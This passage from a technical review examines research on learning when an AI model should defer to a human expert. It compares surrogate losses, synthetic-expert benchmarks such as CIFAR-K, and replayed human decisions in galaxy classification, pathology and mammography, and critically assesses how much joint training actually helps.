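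Assuming that the person is always right makes it attractive to hand cases over to them. With λ and β unchanged, always solving is worth 0.5 when a = 1 but only 0.1 when a = 0.8, and the threshold for accepting the model's answer drops from 0.75 to 0.55. When Bansal and colleagues reran the linear models with a = 0.8, the retrained models for FICO and recidivism no longer stayed uncertain about everything, and they did better on the cases that the person accepted. At a = 0.75 the threshold falls to 0.5. With two classes, a model's confidence in its predicted class is never below 0.5, so the person accepts everything and the best teammate is the most accurate model.

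A standard model can look worse than it needs to when people trust its stated confidence. When Bansal and colleagues raised the penalty for a mistake on FICO to 7, the threshold rose to about 0.94, and the team with the standard linear model did worse than the person alone. This can happen only if the model is overconfident, since a rational person with reliable confidence values could always choose to solve the task alone. They observed that when a team with a standard model falls below the human-only level, retraining moves its utility back towards that level, which an organization could reach by not using the model.

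Bansal and colleagues also modeled an occasionally irrational user, who with a small probability ε chooses at random between accepting and solving. The user then accepts confident recommendations with probability 1 − ε/2 and uncertain ones with probability ε/2. This randomness lowers the best achievable utility but removes the flat region, because even an uncertain recommendation has some chance of being accepted. Training would therefore have a gradient to follow everywhere, though a small one below the threshold when ε is small.

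### Later models of the user

Later researchers replaced the rational user with other models of behaviour. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, objected that people don't accept advice optimally. For each case, they estimate the probability that a person will accept contradictory advice, based partly on the person's confidence in their own judgement, and weight the model's mistakes by that probability. The model can't change the probability by expressing less confidence, so it can't use the method that the FICO and recidivism models used. It can still withhold advice, and it is penalised for each recommendation that contradicts the person. It beat other rule-based models on the team's objective, but again only with simulated humans.

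Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, fitted their model of the user to real behaviour, in which people revised their answers only about half the time. They kept the advice the same and found that exaggerating its stated confidence helped. By contrast, *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that both overconfidence and underconfidence made collaboration results worse.

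A rational user with information of their own may do badly even if the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, confirm that a simple threshold is optimal when the decision depends only on the model's confidence. They then prove that when people also weigh their own confidence, there are situations in which they can't decide optimally if they follow the sensible principle that higher confidence from either side should never make a positive decision less likely. A model can be calibrated on average and still be misleading about the cases a doctor doubts, because those doubts are based on facts the model doesn't have. They don't show how common such situations are. They propose adjusting the model's confidence to account for the person's, which doesn't require retraining the model for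 a team objective.

In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) make a person's trust in the model depend on how often the two agree. Their simulated person ignores the model when confident in their own answer. Otherwise, the person follows the model with a probability equal to the rate at which the two agree on the cases where the person is confident. If a model specializes in the person's weak spots, the person may therefore trust it too little for it to help there. The simulation used a ten-class image task, with the person's error patterns and confidence estimated from 4,644 human annotations.

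| Model | Model alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two specialists, the more confident one advising | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The simulated person alone was right 65.1% of the time. With a single model trained for the team, the team was right 1.8 points more often than with the standard model, but only 1.0 point more often than the standard model alone. Amin and colleagues had stopped training early, at about human accuracy, to leave room for the human to contribute. This left the standard model well short of the accuracy it could have reached, which is when team training can help most. The team with the pair of specialists gained 6.0 points, but the pair would have been right 7.5 points more often without the simulated person.

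## How large are the gains with synthetic experts?

Most simulations of deferral use a much simpler simulated human than Amin and colleagues did. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Mozannar and Sontag paired it with the synthetic expert described earlier, who knows the first K classes and guesses among all ten on the rest. With K = 5, the expert always identifies cats and deer correctly, guesses on dogs and horses, and is right on 55% of images overall. Mozannar and colleagues call this test CIFAR-K.

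CIFAR-K is a favourable setting for learned deferral. The class of an image determines whether the expert knows the answer, so a rejector that can tell the first five classes from the other five has learned nearly everything about the expert. A confidence threshold can't exploit this pattern, because it hands over uncertain pictures of dogs and cats alike, though the expert knows only one of the two. The expert also never tires or improves, and the same formula produces its answers in training and testing. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) calls such experts "rather simplistic", since their skill depends on one feature at most. Human errors are likely to depend on how difficult each case is.

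### How the surrogate losses work

The methods that researchers compare on this test differ mainly in their surrogate loss. In each of them a network produces one score g_i for every class and an extra score g_defer for handing the case over. The highest score decides what the system does. For two of the losses, the scores are first turned into shares that add up to 1:

s_i = exp(g_i) / (sum of exp(g) over all classes and the defer option)

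Write [h = y] for a quantity that is 1 when the human is right and 0 otherwise. The cross-entropy surrogate of Mozannar and Sontag is

−log s_y − [h = y] × log s_defer

When the human is wrong, only the first term remains, which is the ordinary loss for training a classifier. When the human is right, the loss rewards the network for naming the correct class and for deferring. The two shares can add up to at most 1, so the loss on such a case is at least 2 × log 2, or about 1.39.

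If the network can represent any function, minimizing the loss still leads to the best possible team. For input x, let a be the probability that the human is right and η_i the probability that class i is correct. The loss is lowest when s_i = η_i / (1 + a) and s_defer = a / (1 + a), so the largest share goes to the option most likely to be right. The deferral share is not itself an estimate of a, since it should be 0.44 for a human who is right 80% of the time. In a trained network it can exceed 0.5, which would imply that the human is right more than 100% of the time.

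Verma and Nalisnick (2022) criticized this distortion and proposed a one-vs-all surrogate, which treats each score as the answer to a separate yes-or-no question. Let t_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−g_i)). Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, write out the version for several experts, and with a single expert it reduces to

−log t_y − (sum of log(1 − t_i) over the wrong classes) − log t_defer, if the human is right

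−log t_y − (sum of log(1 − t_i) over the wrong classes) − log(1 − t_defer), if the human is wrong

The first two terms are the same in both lines. The human's answer directly affects only the deferral score, which learns to predict whether the human will be right. Training therefore doesn't directly reward the classifier for specializing, and the human's answers can influence the classifier only if the class scores and the deferral score share layers of the network. In a linear model, where every score has its own weights, the method amounts to standard training followed by a learned rule for dividing cases between the classifier and the human.

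The realizable surrogate of Mozannar and colleagues does give the classifier room to specialize:

−2 × log( s_y + [h = y] × s_defer )

The loss adds the shares given to the correct class and to deferring before taking the logarithm. On a case that the human gets right, the network can therefore achieve a low loss by naming the correct class, by deferring, or by any mixture of the two. The table shows the losses on such a case when the remaining classes together receive a share of 1%.

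| Share for the correct class | Share for deferring | Cross-entropy surrogate | Realizable surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1% | 4.63 | 0.02 |
| 49.5% | 49.5% | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 98% | 4.63 | 0.02 |

In the last row, the network already defers to a human who is right. The cross-entropy surrogate still heavily penalizes the network for failing to recognize the class, so training uses some of its limited capacity to reduce that penalty. The realizable surrogate imposes almost no penalty here, which leaves that capacity free for cases the human gets wrong.

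The name refers to a guarantee for "realizable" data, on which some available model and rejector together make no mistakes. On every case, such a pair gives its highest score either to the correct class or to deferring to a human who is right. Multiplying all the scores by a large number pushes the loss towards zero, so minimizing the loss leads to a pair that makes no mistakes. The guarantee assumes that training finds the minimum. Mozannar and colleagues proved that for linear models no efficient method can always get noticeably below 50% error, even when a perfect pair exists, assuming certain problems are as hard as most computer scientists believe. In their experiments, though, ordinary gradient descent reached zero training error on realizable data.

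For non-linear networks, they mix the realizable surrogate with an ordinary classification loss. This gives up the guarantee but lets the network also learn from deferred cases. They use validation data to choose the proportions and a cutoff for deferring. They also tune a weight for the cross-entropy surrogate, but they don't describe tuning a cutoff for either of the earlier surrogates, so the new loss may have a small advantage.

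### Data built for a perfect team

To test the guarantee, Mozannar and colleagues generated points with 30 features and drew two random linear boundaries. The first boundary separates a human side from a model side. On the human side, the labels are random but the human is always right. On the model side, the human errs 30% of the time and the second boundary separates the two classes perfectly. They report that their surrogate and an exact solver came close to zero error while all the other methods failed. The exact solver uses a yes-or-no variable for who handles each training case and searches for the pair of linear rules with the fewest team mistakes. This is practical only for moderately sized problems.

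Their accuracy table contradicts part of that claim. The table includes the mixture-of-experts loss of Madras and colleagues, which weights the model's and the human's losses by the probability of each deciding. It also includes a method called confidence comparison here, which trains a standard classifier and a separate model to predict whether the human will be right, then defers to the human when the human looks more reliable.

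| Method | Perfect linear team exists | CIFAR-K, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable surrogate | 97.9% | 79.5% |
| Cross-entropy surrogate | 89.1% | 78.5% |
| One-vs-all surrogate | 91.8% | 78.6% |
| Mixture of experts | 99.2% | 55.0% |
| Confidence comparison | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Confidence threshold | 88.2% | 74.7% |

The older mixture-of-experts loss did slightly better than the new surrogate on the data for which a perfect linear team exists. This fits Mozannar and Sontag's earlier proof that a version of the mixture-of-experts loss has the same guarantee for realizable data. The one-vs-all surrogate and confidence comparison both scored 91.8%, as we would expect if the two are nearly the same method for linear models.

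It is doubtful that the 6-point lead over confidence comparison reflects a substantial gain from training for the team. On the human side of the data, the labels are random, so every classifier is right half the time there. On the model side, the perfect team's classifier makes no mistakes, so it is also the most accurate classifier on its own. With enough data, a developer who minimized the classifier's own mistakes and then added a good rejector would reach zero error without training for the team. The standard models fell short because they minimized cross-entropy, which the random labels distort. The human's answers help by showing which cases training can safely ignore.

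Mozannar and colleagues also made the task noisier by randomizing some labels on the model side and having the human err on 10% of cases on the human side. The best possible team then errs on about 7.5% of cases. With 1,000 training cases, the results were as follows.

| Method | Team error |
|---|---|
| Best earlier method (cross-entropy surrogate) | 21.4% |
| Realizable surrogate | 17.8% |
| Exact solver | 11.2% |
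| Best possible team | 7.5% |

The new surrogate's 3.6-point lead closes about a quarter of the earlier method's gap to the optimum. The exact solver gains another 6.6 points with the same kind of linear model, so how well a method minimizes team mistakes mattered more here than the choice between these two surrogates. The accuracy table shows lower errors for noisy data, 12.1% for the realizable surrogate and 16.1% for its closest rival. These figures presumably come from a different setting, but the 4-point lead is similar.

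An earlier experiment by Mozannar and Sontag gives better evidence of a gain from specialization. They generated 200 random datasets modeled on their two-group example, with an expert who follows the best possible rule on one of the groups. The team beat confidence comparison by an average of 6.4 points (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 9.1) when trained with a version of the cross-entropy surrogate that drops the classification term whenever the human is right. It also matched a team whose classifier was trained only on the other group and whose rejector was given the groups. The lead disappeared with the original surrogate, because the classifier was still trained to fit cases that it should have left to the expert.

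### The leads on photographs

The leads are smaller on CIFAR-K, where the cross-entropy surrogate beat confidence comparison by 1.0 point, averaged over the values of K. Mozannar and Sontag deliberately weakened a large image network by shrinking it and leaving out data augmentation (adding shifted or flipped copies of the training images). The weakened network was 90.5% accurate, whereas a fully tuned one can reach 96.2%.

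Routing alone could add much more than that. If the standard network's mistakes are spread evenly over the ten classes, then with K = 5 a rejector that recognized the expert's five classes perfectly would remove half of the mistakes. The team's accuracy would rise to about 95.2%, a routing gain of almost 5 points. A real rejector would do worse because it would send the expert some pictures from the other five classes, such as a dog it mistakes for a cat, and the expert is right on only 10% of those.

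The cross-entropy surrogate's lead grew when data were scarce. With K = 5 and 2,000 training images instead of 50,000, it reached 70.1%, compared with 62.3% for confidence comparison. Mozannar and Sontag attribute this to confidence comparison having to train two networks, while their method trains one. If they are right, much of the nearly 8-point lead comes from learning about the images and the expert in a single network rather than from having a classifier that specializes.

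The leads were similar or smaller with other synthetic experts. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the expert was right 94% of the time on the classes it knew. The surrogate beat confidence comparison by 1.6 points on average when the expert knew between 30 and 90 classes, and otherwise performed about the same. Another synthetic expert was a moderator of tweets who knew the answer for 75% of those in African-American English and 90% of the others, and guessed on the rest. The surrogate's team was right on 92.9% of tweets and the confidence comparison team on 92.4%. A rejector given the moderator's formula reached 93.2%, so a better rejector could add little with a standard classifier.

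Mozannar and colleagues used a much smaller, three-layer network. Their surrogate beat the second-best method by 0.8 points on average across the values of K, and by 2.8 at most. The second-best method is often another surrogate, including at K = 5, so these figures mostly measure differences between ways of learning to defer rather than the advantage over standard training.

The K = 5 accuracies in the table allow a rough estimate of that advantage. The realizable surrogate beat confidence comparison by 17.4 points, although Mozannar and Sontag had found an average lead of about 1 point over the same kind of baseline. The standard classifier can't explain most of this gap, because a classifier trained in the same way reached 74.7% with a simple confidence threshold. At least 12.6 of the 17.4 points therefore come from a bad rule for dividing cases between the classifier and the expert, perhaps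 because the classifier was overconfident. The training gain is at most the remaining 4.8 points, and probably smaller, because a threshold ignores which classes the expert knows and a better rule would raise the standard team's score.

The mixture-of-experts loss scored 55.0%, exactly the same as the expert alone, so the system probably deferred every image. In Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, the same approach failed by never deferring. During training, the model's loss fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so the model always looked like the better choice. The mixture-of-experts loss did best on the data with a perfect linear team and worst on CIFAR-K, so success on one synthetic test is poor evidence of success on another.

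### Adding experts

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended these tests to several experts. They developed a family of losses with the guarantee for realizable data and compared one of them with two earlier losses that lack it. On artificial data with a perfect linear team, their losses approached 100% accuracy and the earlier ones did not. They then used four image collections and two experts, one always right on the first 30% of classes and the other on the next 30%. The table compares the new loss with the more accurate of the earlier two on each collection.

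| Images | Accuracy, earlier loss | Accuracy, new loss | Coverage, earlier loss | Coverage, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 92.2% | 67% | 39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.9% | 65.4% | 49% | 34% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 96.1% | 65% | 27% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50.9% | 51.1% | 46% | 22% |

The leads are all below half a point, and Mao and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim to outperform the earlier losses outside the realizable setting, where they describe the accuracy as comparable. However, the new loss uses far more of the experts' time. For every hundred house-number images, it consults an expert on about 38 more and gets 0.17 more right. If a consultation costs more than about 0.5% as much as a mistake, the earlier loss gives the better team.

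Another of their experiments shows that expertise can be hard to predict even when it is tied to classes. They trained only the rule for choosing among three experts who between them know every class, so a perfect rule would make no mistakes. With their loss, the rule reached 93.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 46.6% on Tiny ImageNet, where always choosing the expert who knows 40% of the classes would score about 40%.

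Adding experts can make the team worse. Liu and colleagues trained an image network on ImageNet, a large photo collection that includes 120 dog breeds, and added simulated dog experts. Each expert was 85% accurate on five breeds of their own, 75% accurate on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. With the existing surrogates, the error rose steeply as experts joined, whereas an ideal system's error would never rise because it could ignore any expert it didn't need.

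| Loss | Team error, 4 experts | Team error, 20 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy surrogate | 42.7% | 48.0% |
| One-vs-all surrogate | 45.8% | 66.6% |
| Cross-entropy with Liu and colleagues' correction | 42.1% | 41.3% |
| One-vs-all with Liu and colleagues' correction | 42.4% | 42.3% |

They attribute this to the loss adding a term for every expert who is right. For the cross-entropy surrogate, the ideal share for a class is its probability divided by 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. With 20 experts and a picture of a dog, that divisor is about 16. If the correct breed has a probability of 90% and the runner-up 5%, their ideal shares are 5.6% and 0.3%, and the difference is harder for the network to learn. The correction counts only the highest-scoring expert among those who are right, which keeps the divisor at 2 or below.

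This explanation fits the cross-entropy surrogate better than the one-vs-all surrogate, which degraded more. The class terms in the one-vs-all loss don't contain the experts' answers, however many experts there are, so the harm in this case presumably arises in the layers that the class scores share with the 20 deferral scores.

With 20 experts, the correction lowers the cross-entropy team's error by 6.7 points, but most of that gain undoes damage from the earlier loss. Even with the correction, the 16 extra experts reduce the error by only 0.8 points.

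Liu and colleagues could isolate this failure because they added synthetic experts with known skills one group at a time and kept everything else the same, which would be very difficult with real specialists. The ten versions of the CIFAR-K expert supply 600,000 answers for free, whereas a laboratory would have to pay people for each one. With fully artificial data, unlike recorded human answers, the researcher also knows the lowest achievable error, and so can split a 17.8% error into 7.5 points that no method could remove and 10.3 that a better one might. Synthetic experts are well suited to finding faults in a method, but they can't establish how much a real team would gain.

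### More realistic experts, and wrong ones

Alves and colleagues tried to make the simulation more realistic. They created teams of nine synthetic fraud analysts whose probability of error depends on the features of each case, and who can each review only a limited number of alerts. Missed frauds and false alarms have different costs. Their system estimates how likely each analyst is to be right, then assigns all the cases together within these limits. It needs only one analyst's answer per training case, while most methods for several experts need every expert's answer.

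The system reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. This is evidence that better routing has value under realistic constraints, but it isn't a training gain, because Alves and colleagues train the classifier separately for its own accuracy. They chose to do this because a classifier trained for the team performs worst on the cases it would normally hand over, and it may have to decide those cases when analysts are off duty. In the worked example with case types A and B, the retrained model is 76% accurate without the human and the standard model 83%, so the retrained model's 8-point advantage with the human would become a 7-point disadvantage when the human is absent.

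A developer may also be wrong about how good the expert is. CIFAR-K can't measure the effect of this error, because its expert follows the same formula in training and testing. In the worked example, the model was retrained for a human who was right on 95% of type A. If the real person is right on only 80%, the team with the retrained model scores 0.60 × 80% + 0.40 × 85% = 82%, while the standard model would score 83% alone. If the person's accuracy on type A is below about 82%, the developer would have done better to keep the standard model and let it decide every case.

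## How large are the gains when recorded human answers are replayed?

In 2020, Wilder and colleagues compared jointly trained systems with systems that pair a standard model with a separate rule for consulting a person. They used replayed human answers rather than a synthetic expert. The difference in performance between the two kinds of system approximates the gain from joint training.

Wilder and colleagues used two collections of recorded answers. In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort images of galaxies into five classes. The researchers trained models on 10,000 images and tested them on 4,000. They used one volunteer's label as the human answer and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers as the correct answer. CAMELYON16 contains slides of lymph-node tissue from women with a history of breast cancer, and the task is to detect whether the cancer has spread. A panel of pathologists had diagnosed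 127 of the slides under realistic time pressure, and an expert with unlimited time had supplied the correct answers. Each simulated consultation used one answer drawn from the panel.

### Two ways to train jointly

In the direct method, which Wilder and colleagues call "discriminative", one function predicts the answer and another produces a number q between 0 and 1, the weight on consulting the person. Write m_y for the probability that the model gives to the correct answer and c for the fee. As before, [h = y] is 1 when the person is right and 0 otherwise. With the usual logarithmic loss, and with the person's answer always adopted, the joint loss is

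−log( (1 − q) × m_y + q × [h = y] ) + c × q

In use, the system consults the person if q exceeds (1 − q) times the model's highest class probability. Apart from the fee and a constant factor, the training loss is the realizable surrogate that Mozannar and colleagues published in 2023, with q as the share for deferring and (1 − q) × m_y as the share for the correct class.

Like that surrogate, the joint loss lets the model specialize. Raising m_y from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the loss by 1.39 when the person is wrong about a case, whatever q is. When the person is right, the same change lowers the loss by 1.07 if q is 0.1, but by only 0.06 if q is 0.9.

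The value-of-information method estimates how much a person's answer would help before asking for it. One network estimates how likely each answer is to be correct from the case alone, another predicts what the person will say, and a third updates the first estimate once the person has answered. Suppose a slide has a 70% chance of showing cancer, so answering "cancer" without asking is right 70% of the time. The pathologist has a 60% chance of saying "cancer", which would raise the probability of cancer to 95%. If the pathologist says "no cancer", the probability of no cancer is 67.5%. Asking first would make the final answer right 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 67.5% = 84% of the time, so it is worthwhile if the fee is below 0.14. The system can still overrule the pathologist if the third network favours the other answer.

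Both methods have a fixed version for comparison. In the direct method, developers fit the query rule to a standard model. In the value-of-information method, they train the three networks separately and calibrate their probabilities. The joint version of this method replaces the yes-or-no choices with smooth approximations and trains all three networks on the team's loss.

### The cuts in total loss

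The table shows how much joint training reduced total loss (mistakes plus fees) for the value-of-information method. The averages and ranges cover fees from 0 to 0.2, and a negative number means joint training did worse.

| Data and network | Average cut | Range | Average cut, missed cancers count double | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo, one layer | 38.9% | 21.8 to 73.3% | – | – |
| Galaxy Zoo, two layers, 50 units | 9.0% | 2.1 to 14.0% | – | – |
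| Galaxy Zoo, two layers, 100 units | 8.9% | −1.1 to 13.5% | – | – |
| CAMELYON16, one layer | 4.5% | −3.1 to 10.4% | 5.1% | −1.3 to 15.2% |
| CAMELYON16, two layers, 20 units | 1.8% | 0.3 to 2.7% | 1.9% | −0.8 to 4.9% |
| CAMELYON16, two layers, 50 units | 0.03% | 0.0 to 2.3% | 1.7% | −0.7 to 2.3% |

Wilder and colleagues write that the joint models "uniformly outperform or tie" the fixed ones. But in five of these nine comparisons, the joint model did worse at one or more fees.

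If the fixed team's total loss equaled that of 10 mistakes per hundred cases, a 9% cut would save the equivalent of only 0.9 mistakes per hundred, and some of that saving could come from consulting people less often.

### Capacity and unequal costs

Joint training cuts loss most for the weakest model, which has one layer. On Galaxy Zoo, losses differed so much between the one-layer and two-layer value-of-information models that Wilder and colleagues left the one-layer results out of their plots. The one-layer losses were presumably much higher, in which case a developer would do better to start with two layers, where joint training still cuts loss by about 9%. Going from 50 to 100 units hardly changed that figure.

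On CAMELYON16, the direct method also helped weaker models most. Joint training cut total loss by up to 20% with one layer and by up to 15% with two layers of 20 units, but only tied with the fixed version at 50 units. On Galaxy Zoo, the stronger model gained more, with a cut of 29% for two layers and 10–15% for one. The claim that weak models benefit most therefore holds for three of the four combinations of method and dataset. Wilder and colleagues don't explain the exception, even though it is one of the larger gains.

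They defend using small models by arguing that large ones overfit when data are limited. This argument is good for a dataset of 127 slides but weaker for one of 10,000 galaxy images.

Joint training can also be more useful when some mistakes count more than others. If a missed cancer counts twice as much as a false alarm, it matters more which mistakes a model avoids when it can't avoid them all. Missing a cancer does less harm if a pathologist will catch it than if the pathologist would probably miss it too. When Wilder and colleagues doubled the penalty for missed cancers, the average cut for the value-of-information method rose by 0.6, 0.1 and 1.7 percentage points for the three networks. With the direct method, the two-layer networks went from a tie to a cut of up to 10%.

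### Where the pathologists went wrong

Wilder and colleagues looked for a pattern in the pathologists' mistakes by fitting a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about features of the slide. Two features were enough to isolate a group with 10% of the slides and over 68% of the errors. The pathologists' error rate in this group was about 19 times their rate on the other slides.

In this group, the fixed model with two layers of 50 units was wrong 29% of the time, and the joint model made no mistakes. In another group, where the pathologists were almost always right, the joint model made more mistakes than the fixed one. Team training is meant to produce this specialization, and here it did so with real diagnoses rather than answers generated by a formula.

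However, the effect on the team was small. The group contains about 13 slides, so the joint model corrected about four diagnoses, or 3% of all slides. Total loss fell by only 2%, much less than it would have if the team had made 3 fewer mistakes per hundred slides. Either new mistakes and fees elsewhere cancelled most of the improvement, or the fixed team had already avoided some of these mistakes by consulting a pathologist. Wilder and colleagues also found the group by searching the same small set of slides, so the contrast might be weaker on new slides.

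On Galaxy Zoo, with a fee of 0.1, the joint system queried volunteers more often about classes that are hard for the model and less often about the most common class, which is easy for it and makes up over 70% of images. On one of the rarer classes, the joint model made more mistakes than the fixed model on its own but fewer with volunteers. Wilder and colleagues say that the slight increase in queries can't alone explain this improvement.

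### Was the comparison fair?

The reported cuts in loss may overstate the gain from joint training, because the joint models had extra tuning. Wilder and colleagues trained them with a range of weights on mistakes relative to consultations, then reported the version with the lowest total loss at each fee. They describe no such selection for the fixed models. They also don't state which data they used to choose. If they used the test cases, part of the reported cut may also be luck.

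Wilder and colleagues report that all the differences between joint and fixed models on Galaxy Zoo were statistically significant. They also report significant differences for the direct method on CAMELYON16 (p < 0.001), though this can't apply to the networks that tied.

For the value-of-information method on CAMELYON16, some of the differences were not statistically significant. Wilder and colleagues write that the larger differences "approach significance", and give the example of p < 0.15 for the largest difference in each of two plots. The usual cutoff is 0.05, and picking out the largest difference makes a low p-value more likely even if joint training has no effect. One slide is 0.8% of the collection, so a 2% cut in total loss is worth less than one diagnosis unless the total loss is above 0.39. These results are therefore compatible with no gain from joint training.

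### A second comparison of joint and separate training

In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) also compared joint training with a form of staged training, a two-stage system. Their model has to learn from records of past decisions, which show whether the chosen action earned a reward but not what the alternatives would have earned. They replayed the answers of five crowd workers who had annotated passages from biomedical papers. A correct answer earns 1 point, and consulting a worker incurs a fee. The table gives the total reward over about 300 test passages.

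| Fee | Workers alone | Model alone | Two-stage team | Joint team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 231.5 | 250.3 |
| 0.05 | 235.3 | 231.2 | 231.3 | 237.5 |
| 0.1 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 231.0 | 239.7 |
| 0.3 | 160.3 | 231.2 | 231.2 | 230.3 |

When workers charge no fee, the joint team earns 18.8 more than the two-stage team, but so would a team that sent every passage to a worker. The two-stage team earns almost the same as the model alone at every fee, so its rejector evidently failed to learn when workers are worth consulting. At a fee of 0.1, the joint team earns nearly 9 more than both the two-stage team and the better member, or about 3 points per hundred passages. This lead is an upper estimate of the gain from training, because a two-stage team with a better rejector might have achieved some of it.

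The joint team also earns more at a fee of 0.1 than at 0.05. The higher fee can't be what raises earnings, since the system trained for a fee of 0.1 would earn more if the fee were 0.05. Variation in training must therefore account for at least 2 of these reward points.

Gao and colleagues' other set of recorded answers, from 18 crowd workers, separates the gains from routing and joint training more cleanly. The reward was 53.8 for the workers alone, 66.5 for the model alone, 77.1 for the two-stage team and 79.2 for the joint team. Routing added 10.6 to the model's reward and joint training added another 2.1, so about five-sixths of the improvement did not require retraining the model.

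### Routing gains with doctors' recorded decisions

Other researchers have replayed doctors' decisions while keeping the diagnostic model fixed. Their results are routing gains and provide no evidence about retraining.

In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied photographs of the retina that doctors had graded for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by high blood sugar. The correct answer was the grade that several doctors agreed on after discussion. Two small networks predicted how likely a doctor and the diagnostic model were to be wrong about each image. The system then assigned the model the images where its predicted advantage over the doctor was greatest.

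Doctors were wrong on about 5.5% of images, the model on 4% and the combination on 3.5%. The combination's gain over the model alone is half a percentage point, or one-eighth of the model's mistakes. Part of that gain comes from second opinions rather than from a better choice of who decides, because Raghu and colleagues kept the total number of doctors' grades constant. If the model took half the images, each remaining image received two grades instead of one. They also tried different shares of automation on the same images they used for evaluation, so the best result is probably slightly better than it would be on new images.

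Doctors had a lower estimated chance of error than the model on only about 5% of images, which helps explain the small gain. When Raghu and colleagues ranked the images by the actual error rates of the doctors and the model, the gains were much larger. Better predictions of who would be wrong could therefore have increased the gain without changing the model.

CoDoC is a deferral system that works with any finished diagnostic model. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) tested it on past readings of mammograms and chest X-rays in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, a preprint that led to a *Nature Medicine* paper in 2023. CoDoC receives only the model's confidence score. It uses past cases to estimate how often the model and the clinicians are right at each score, smooths these estimates, and defers to clinicians in the ranges where they do better. Dvijotham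 and colleagues kept the diagnostic models fixed because regulation and intellectual property often prevent changes to medical products. They suggest that training the diagnostic model and the deferral system together might improve accuracy further, but did not test this.

The table lists sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the system flags), then specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the system clears). For tuberculosis (TB), flagging a person means sending them for a laboratory test.

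| Readings | Clinicians | Model alone | With CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, one reader | 62.7% / 92.8% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 64.4% / 96.5% |
| UK mammograms, double reading | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| US mammograms, one reader | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |
| TB X-rays, third manufacturer | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |
| TB X-rays, fifth manufacturer | 89.4% / 62.4% | 92.8% / 69.1% | 91.8% / 71.7% |

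The second row is the most impressive. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram and may ask for a third opinion. The test set covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had cancer. Compared with this double reading, CoDoC would have found about 3 more cancers, raised about 200 fewer false alarms, and cut readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7.

Some reported improvements are less clear. With a different setting and a single reader, CoDoC raised sensitivity to 72.6%, 7.7 points above the model alone, but specificity fell by 2.1 points. That drop still counted as "non-inferior" because the study's margin was 5 points. Among these women, that setting would have found about 32 more cancers and caused more than 500 extra false alarms.

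All five commercial TB systems outperformed the radiologists, yet deferral significantly improved three of them, raising specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points. It did not significantly improve the two strongest. To find out whether a better rule could have helped those two, Dvijotham and colleagues fitted a rule with up to ten separate ranges of scores directly to the test data. Even this rule barely improved on the two models. The result sets a limit only for rules that use the confidence score alone. A rejector that also used the X-ray, or a retrained model, might have done better.

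Wang, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Collaborative Multi-modal Multi-rater Learning for Endometriosis Diagnosis*, fed three clinicians' recorded answers into a model along with the MRI scans. The combined system was right on 80% of cases, compared with 70% for the clinicians' majority vote and 63% for a version without their answers. There were only 30 test cases, so the lead over the vote was three patients. The system used all three clinicians' answers on every case, with no deferral. Wang and colleagues didn't compare it with a rule for combining the same answers with a fixed model's predictions, so the lead can't be attributed to training.

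### What replay preserves and what it misses

Replay keeps real patterns of error, such as the small group of slides on which the pathologists made most of their mistakes. It also preserves the benefit of information that the model lacked. At one US screening centre, the radiologists whose readings Dvijotham and colleagues replayed could also consult three-dimensional breast images. Replay can show how much results vary between people. In the UK data, CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader whose decisions it had not seen in training.

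The correct answers in a replay may depend on the recorded human decisions. For the US mammograms in the table, a case counted as cancer only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days. A woman whose radiologist saw nothing suspicious was unlikely to have a biopsy that soon, so the records would leave out many cancers that radiologists overlooked. The UK data included 39 months of follow-up. This difference probably helps explain why the recorded sensitivity of a single reader was 96.7% in the US data and 62.7% in the UK data. Leaving out overlooked cancers may also make deferring to clinicians look safer than it is.

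Recorded answers also don't show how a person would act inside the new system. Raghu and colleagues had several grades per image, so they could measure the value of a second doctor's grade, but they could not measure the value of giving one doctor more time. Dvijotham and colleagues assumed that clinicians read each case independently of the model, and called for prospective studies to measure the effects of real interaction. Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as "hypothetical" when it announced the *Nature Medicine* paper.

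Deferral would also change the mix of cases that people see. In the UK test set, about 16 in every 1,000 women had cancer. If a system sent 15% of the mammograms to a reader, including half of the cancers, about 53 in every 1,000 cases the reader saw would have cancer. That is more than three times the usual rate, but the replayed answers would stay the same.

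## What do benchmarks built from annotators' labels measure?

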